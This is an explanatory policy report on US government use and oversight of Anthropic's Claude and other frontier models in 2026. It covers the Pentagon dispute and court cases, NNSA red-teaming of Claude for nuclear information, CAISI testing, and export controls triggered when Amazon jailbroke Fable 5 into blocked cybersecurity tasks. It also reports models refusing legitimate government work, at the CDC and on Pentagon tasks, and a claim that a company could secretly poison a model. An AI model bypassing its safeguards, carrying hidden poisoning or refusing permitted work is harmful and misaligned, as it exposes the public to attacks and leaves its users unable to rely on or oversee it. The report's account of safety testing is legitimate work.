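**Permitted uses.** The March draft included rights for the government to use the AI it bought. The subject was sensitive because GSA published the draft a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of its models. The final clause overrides a supplier's terms of service and other policies wherever they conflict with it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). AI companies usually list forbidden uses in such policies, so a company that wants to forbid a particular use would presumably be safer negotiating that limit into the contract.

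A supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a change that makes a model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. This helps scientists who rely on a hosted model, although they could work with it for several days before learning that it has got worse. The supplier must also use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and the government may run its own automated tests of the model.

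Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the supplier of a "fully open" model, one with public weights, code and training data. Ai2's Olmo 3 would probably qualify. The exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published.

### Praise and objections

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had criticised the June draft for its political requirements and for rules that might exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the draft. Nvidia argued that a supplier's obligations should depend on whether it handles government data rather than on who developed the model, and GSA largely adopted that approach.

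Reactions to the final text were warmer. In an interview for *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman said "Hallelujah" about the near-disappearance of "unbiased AI principles". She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but GSA could not drop it completely because a 2025 executive order still applies it to federal purchases. She also liked the definition of government usage context, which resembles a test she had proposed in July.

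Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final clause a significant improvement, but he thought officials could still interpret words like "objectivity" broadly to put political pressure on a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had a similar worry about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". She supports testing for bias but does not know what that phrase means, and fears officials could use it to reject companies whose models produce answers they dislike. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

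Agencies have the right to suspend a model at any time, but they still have to pay most of the cost of leaving. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier has to pay for removing the system, but only up to 25% of the value of the affected order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order. If the agency leaves because it has found a better or cheaper model, the supplier owes nothing under this provision.

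## The order to remove Claude from federal agencies

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without restrictions. In response, the Treasury, the State Department and HHS dropped Claude within days of each other. The science agencies had no part in the dispute, but several were using Claude by then, and the order applied to them too.

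### Claude at the science agencies

Lawrence Livermore had adopted Claude most widely. In 2025, after a pilot and an event for thousands of its scientists, it offered access to all its staff, up to 10,000 people. Staff would use Claude to analyse datasets, generate hypotheses and automate routine tasks, and the users would include teams in climate science and supercomputing, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*.

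Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also had Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA, had used it to help plan a drive on Mars, the laboratory's first AI-planned drive there. FedScoop found in the 2025 AI inventories that Idaho National Laboratory was only testing Claude. Most of this evidence shows who could use Claude, not how much they relied on it, since many people with accounts may not use them in a normal week.

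Anthropic's closest work with government scientists was on nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous information out of it. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

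A company can't easily do this testing by itself. Much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is secret, so the company's staff may not recognise a dangerous answer. NNSA's specialists can, but they need a company to give them the model.

After a year of tests, the partners started building a safeguard. Anthropic says NNSA gave it indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. The company used them to make a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two kinds. It was 96% accurate in testing, and by August 2025 Anthropic was running it on a small part of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The indicators presumably also let NNSA share some of its expertise without revealing weapons secrets.

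### "Any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the best account of the dispute with the Pentagon. It sets out the facts that neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements of the same size.

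The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

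Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the weapons prohibition because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully obtain millions of scattered records of people's movements and purchases, too many for analysts to read, and use a model to combine them into a profile of every person. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

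Hegseth held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official also raised the practical objection that the two prohibited categories had large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate individual cases with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two sides argued about whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

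The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, gives the best version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier creates a risk to operations if it can withhold a critical technology, change it or attach conditions to it, even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

Amodei's argument about weapons is easier for a buyer to accept than his argument about surveillance. Manufacturers often tell customers what a product can't safely do, and the Pentagon could have tested his claim about Claude. His objection to surveillance is about what the law should forbid, so he would object even if Claude did the job perfectly. Hegseth could reasonably reply that Congress should decide this, but Congress is slow, and a company that supplies the tool in the meantime is partly responsible for how its customer uses it.

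It is also unclear how far apart the two sides were. Shortly after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". That principle is weaker than Anthropic's, since an officer could take responsibility for an autonomous weapon and then let it choose its own targets. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

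### The order and the designation

The Pentagon's alternatives to Claude were weaker than Hegseth suggested. He told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that he had many other suppliers to choose from, but the senior official who spoke to Axios admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Claude had been the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

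At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

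Trump announced his decision on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

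Hegseth's addition could have affected the national laboratories even without Trump's order, because some of the contractors that run them, such as Battelle and the University of California, also work for the military. Read literally, the addition would have forced these contractors to choose between working for the military and using Claude, even for unclassified climate research. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the addition.

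Anthropic received two formal designations on 4 March. They were made under different laws, so the company had to challenge them in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

The designation was a much bigger threat to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, which would end its business with federal agencies and defence contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. It gave this estimate as evidence in the lawsuit, where it had a reason to choose a high figure, but the government did not rebut it. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's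 actions.

### What happened at the agencies

The Pentagon, where Claude was hardest to replace, gave itself 180 days to remove it. Civilian agencies mostly acted within a week. GSA cancelled its $1 deal and removed Claude from its catalogue and from USAi. HHS told staff they could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive*. NASA ended at least some access to Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model on 28 February, the day after the order.

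The Energy Department announced a review of all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. NNSA went further and told its teams to "pause work" it was funding wherever they were using Anthropic's models. It also sent the company stop-work orders, which halt work under a contract without cancelling it.

These orders put the joint work on nuclear risk in doubt, since NNSA was Anthropic's partner in it. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier it had built. But each new model may be able to provide more information than the last, and without NNSA's specialists the company would find it harder to tell whether any of that information was dangerous. Trump's order did not reduce that danger, because it stopped federal employees from using Claude but left it available to the public.

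It is unclear how much the laboratories lost. In its statement, the department did not name a replacement for Claude or give a timetable for the review. Lin cites the stop-work orders in her ruling but does not say which research they halted or when it resumed.

The order was in full effect for only about four weeks, because Lin temporarily blocked it on 26 March. If Livermore lost Claude for that whole time, and 2,000 of its staff had each been saving an hour a week with it, the laboratory would have lost 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. That is a small loss for an institution of 10,000 people, and smaller still if the staff switched to another company's chatbot. Another chatbot could not replace Claude in the nuclear testing, because testing Gemini reveals very little about Claude.

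Lin's decision allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to. Cautious managers might well have waited for the courts to finish, so some laboratories may have gone without Claude for much longer than four weeks.

### Who controls a model after delivery

Both lawsuits depended partly on the technical question of whether Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael warned that it could do so if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. The memo was the only analysis Lin reviewed that supported the designation.

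Anthropic gave evidence that it could not interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation. It has no more access to a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems than OpenAI has to o3 on Venado. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The government did not dispute any of this. Its lawyers dropped the claim about interference and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

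Anthropic can therefore control Claude Gov only through training, before delivery. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and the model will still refuse them on a computer with no outside connection. But the two disputed prohibitions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Trained refusals had already caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Still, a scientist who studies dangerous pathogens or nuclear materials has good reason to ask what a model will refuse before building a project around it.

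### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", Hegseth had accused it of arrogance, and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Under the Pentagon's rules, the intelligence under secretary should have provided the risk assessment, not the official negotiating the contract.

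Lin also ruled that the Energy Department, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had acted unlawfully by ending their use of Claude on Trump's order. She ruled for NASA, HHS and the Commerce Department on this claim because Anthropic had not shown that their steps were final decisions. She objected mainly to the reason for the order, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

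Four weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a disagreement about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

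This was probably the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon used Claude through Palantir, a software company. The official who spoke to Axios claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the raid, and had seemed to disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude being used that way.

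| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation | The second designation |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The supply chain security act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Possible source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
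| Chance to respond | Unlawfully denied | Fair |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The first covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin took this to mean covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The 2018 law covers any person who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design so as to disrupt its use. A company that trains its model to refuse some tasks fits that description more easily. But the same sentence lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so a judge could conclude that the 2018 law requires bad intent.

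Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. She presumably thought that Anthropic did not meet it. She had already strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. Rao called AI tools "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

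Both courts applied the same First Amendment to much the same events, so their disagreement about free speech can't come from the wording of the laws. The government's best evidence is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and Hegseth acted only after it refused a term he wanted from every supplier. Lin answered that the two prohibitions had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a top secret clearance. She added that, by the government's own argument about poisoned models, Anthropic would have remained a risk even if it had signed.

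Lin's reasoning is most convincing for the broadest measures, because a worry about Claude's reliability in combat can't explain why NASA had to stop using it. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is more convincing for the Pentagon's own systems, where a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. But even there, the Pentagon could have taken the milder step of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement instead of a rarely used security law, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out.

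The D.C. Circuit's decision could also affect other suppliers. All the leading models refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning might apply to any of their makers after a dispute over contract terms. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling because it creates uncertainty for contractors.

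### Who may use Claude now

Civilian agencies may use Claude again, and many can now get newer versions of it. In September 2026 Anthropic added its Fable 5.1 model to Claude for Government, its service for public agencies. Teresa Carlson, who runs its public sector business, said that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). FedRAMP High is the strictest federal security standard for unclassified cloud services. GSA again lists Claude at a discount, and HHS plans to buy it without competition. Anthropic was also among the companies that pledged credits to the Genesis Mission in October.

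Some agencies had returned much earlier. In April, Anthropic began offering selected partners Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) started using it that month. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic was an unacceptable risk. The Commerce Department restricted newer Claude models for about three weeks in June over a separate cybersecurity concern, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). It is unclear whether NNSA has resumed its nuclear tests with Anthropic.

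The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. For contractors, the exclusion is narrower than Hegseth announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there did not stop a military contractor from using Claude for its other federal work. They said the contractor could even use it as a general tool for writing military software. The second designation presumably does not restrict contractors' non-military work either. If so, a national laboratory can use Claude for Energy Department research even if the contractor that runs the laboratory also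 works for the Pentagon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. The government had also appealed against Lin's March decision, but that appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If a higher court sides with the government on Trump's order, agencies might have to remove Claude a second time. Agencies building new tools on Claude therefore have good reason to keep another company's model ready.

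## Government testing of models before release

NNSA's work with Anthropic covered only the danger of nuclear weapons. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has the broader job of testing frontier models, though it has never built one. It can download and test open-weight models without permission, but it can test the leading American models before release only if their makers agree.

### How CAISI gets access

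CAISI began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to provide its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and moved its focus towards national security and foreign models.

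On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new mission. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements allow tests on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

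Companies often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to measure the model's abilities. If the public version refuses a request, testers learn that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. They still need the public version to measure how well the safeguards hold.

NIST did not announce how many days of access CAISI gets, or what it may publish without a company's approval. Time matters because a model's score depends partly on the tools and instructions testers give it, and finding a good combination takes many attempts. IFP adds that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, since a wrong answer may come from a flawed question.

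CAISI has about $15 million for this work in fiscal 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 in total, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing. IFP also estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. For fiscal 2027, NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a planned increase from $11 million to $28 million.

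The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. The British institute, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers, so a tester evidently doesn't need them to find flaws that companies will acknowledge, but it does seem to need money and staff.

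### One evaluation in detail

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Its staff ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that they had set it up properly. They used nine tests in five fields, including these:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
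|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek was close to the American models in science and mathematics but far behind them on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or the questions can get into the training data by accident. A government tester that only repeated public tests would add little to what the companies already report.

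CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then fits θ and δ to the results. On the scale CAISI published, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

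CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The eight-month figure combines a wide gap in hacking with almost none in mathematics. CAISI's mission includes promoting American AI abroad, which gives it a reason to rate Chinese models poorly. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where it compared costs.

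CAISI published this evaluation on 1 May. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. CAISI would continue to test models and share the results within the government. The White House can therefore keep CAISI's findings from the public, whatever the companies have agreed to. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt (Budd (2026)).

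### The order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the event because he feared the order would weaken the American lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final order cut this to 30.

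The law firm Ropes & Gray describes how the process is meant to work. Agencies led by the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive US networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. The developer of a covered model may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early to protect important systems. Trump stated in the order that it did not authorise mandatory licences or approval for new models.

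The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability, since its staff attack and defend computer networks. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for companies to train their models on them, which is presumably one reason CAISI keeps PortBench private. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, so CAISI would have to examine it under its own agreements.

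Under the order, the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic.

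### Mythos in classified systems

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its strongest model with safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Only approved users could use Mythos 5, the less restricted version. In Anthropic's own testing, Mythos had taken 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

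On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Without context, the remark could suggest that the model had attacked the government.

Later in June, an unnamed US official corrected the story in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together, through the company's programme for selected Mythos partners. Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write code to exploit it and get past any other defences.

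The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public evidence is a senator's second-hand remark and an anonymous correction. Even the weaker version matters to the question of government dependence on AI companies, because in it some of the country's most secretive agencies were using a private company's model to find security flaws in their own systems.

### The export controls

On the same day as Warner's remark, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models ("jailbreak" them). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked.

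The following afternoon, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick ordering it not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a government licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

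The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that led up to the letter. The administration's account comes mainly from anonymous officials in Axios' *"They screwed us"* and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and through a source who spoke to Axios.

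| | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing Fable 5 | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved the release after weeks of joint testing |
| Amazon's finding | A national security concern | A narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known flaws |
| Response to the warning | Anthropic dismissed the problem while officials spent hours "begging" it to cooperate | The company never refused to resolve the problem |
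| Earlier access to Mythos abroad | Anthropic gave access to an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party | The company withdrew a telecom firm's access without needing a threat |

Anthropic said the jailbreak was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. This request is hard to block, because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives supported the company in an open letter, saying the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good". Many of them rely on AI models for their own security work, so they had an interest in keeping access.

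Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos, the model behind Fable's safeguards, was unusually dangerous, so administration officials could reasonably worry that one small gap in those safeguards would lead to larger ones. But they never published their evidence, and the public evidence better supports Anthropic's claim that this particular jailbreak did little harm. It is much harder to tell who behaved worse in the private talks.

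On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards against the method Amazon found (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations.

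The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so on 26 June the company released it to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 that month because of the separate dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 23 June. Anthropic had announced on 12 June that it was turning the model off for all customers, so those parts of the NSA had presumably kept it under a special arrangement. Three weeks before the report, Trump had made the NSA responsible for deciding which models were dangerous enough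 to review.

### The framework since August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials met with these three and other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, to go through the framework, and the companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

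The administration decided not to publish the framework, even though the order classified only the benchmark and the threshold. Only participating companies, including established developers, can see the details, so a small developer outside the group can't find out in advance what the government would expect of it.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters a lot for the quality of testing, because if the framework keeps unreleased models from the British institute, companies will lose the outside tester that has given them the largest number of publicly acknowledged findings.

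The framework's success is hard to judge because the government has not published a list of covered models, the length of any review, or a case in which the NSA's tests led a company to change or delay a release. Getting the largest developers to take part is an achievement for a voluntary scheme, but they agreed a month after the export controls ended, so the threat of more controls may explain their agreement better than the scheme's merits do.

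### Whether a tester that needs consent can be strict

The main objection to this system is that companies can limit their cooperation. A company can refuse to hand over a model, offer a few days of access instead of a month, or keep its safeguards on during testing. It can also ignore the results, since neither the companies nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. This gives CAISI a reason to be lenient, because it might lose access to a company's next model if it writes a harsh report.

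The counterargument is that the companies also deal with the rest of the government, which has coercive powers. In June it used them within a day of Amazon's call. Critics with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary system was already compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites GPT-5.6 as evidence that other companies had taken note.

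A threat like this can give a company a financial reason to accept early testing. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a company $300 million in sales, and a forced shutdown would cost it $2 billion. The company should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 15 percentage points. With no threat of a shutdown, the company would accept only if the tests were worth $300 million in some other way, such as by finding flaws before customers did.

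The reply shows why companies would agree to tests, but not that the tests are strict, because the June decision was not based on a test. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and the findings had little influence on the decision. The government acted after a phone call from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. Officials who can stop a model but don't rely on their testers could block a fairly safe model and let a dangerous one through. Under strict testing, bad results would reliably lead to consequences and good results would reliably protect the company. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing for weeks, but this did not protect it.

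Coercion can also make testing worse. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. For example, a company that discovers a jailbreak in its own model would have to weigh CAISI's help against the risk of losing the product for three weeks.

The legal basis for using these powers on AI models is also uncertain. Just Security argues that the president could not create a mandatory permit system without a law authorizing it, and Trump's order does not cite one. Lutnick relied on existing export laws instead. The Atlantic Council considers them a poor fit because export controls on AI normally target a particular harmful use, not a whole service. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle how far the government's power extends.

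The threat also creates a problem for the government, because its own cyber defenders want to use the models that it might have to shut down. Some of these defenders had trouble getting access even before June. According to IFP, the agency that helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure from hackers still did not have Mythos weeks after Anthropic first released it.

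## Companies find weaknesses in encryption and tell the government

In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet and reported them to the government. Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a hard test of the idea that the government depends on AI companies, because intelligence agencies led the field for decades and still have plenty of experts. The NSA, which does this work and now also judges the hacking abilities of AI models, claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

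### The agencies' secret lead

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. Around 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a general way of attacking ciphers, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained that IBM had discovered the technique by 1974, about 16 years before the academics published it, and had designed DES to withstand it. IBM kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, which already knew of it.

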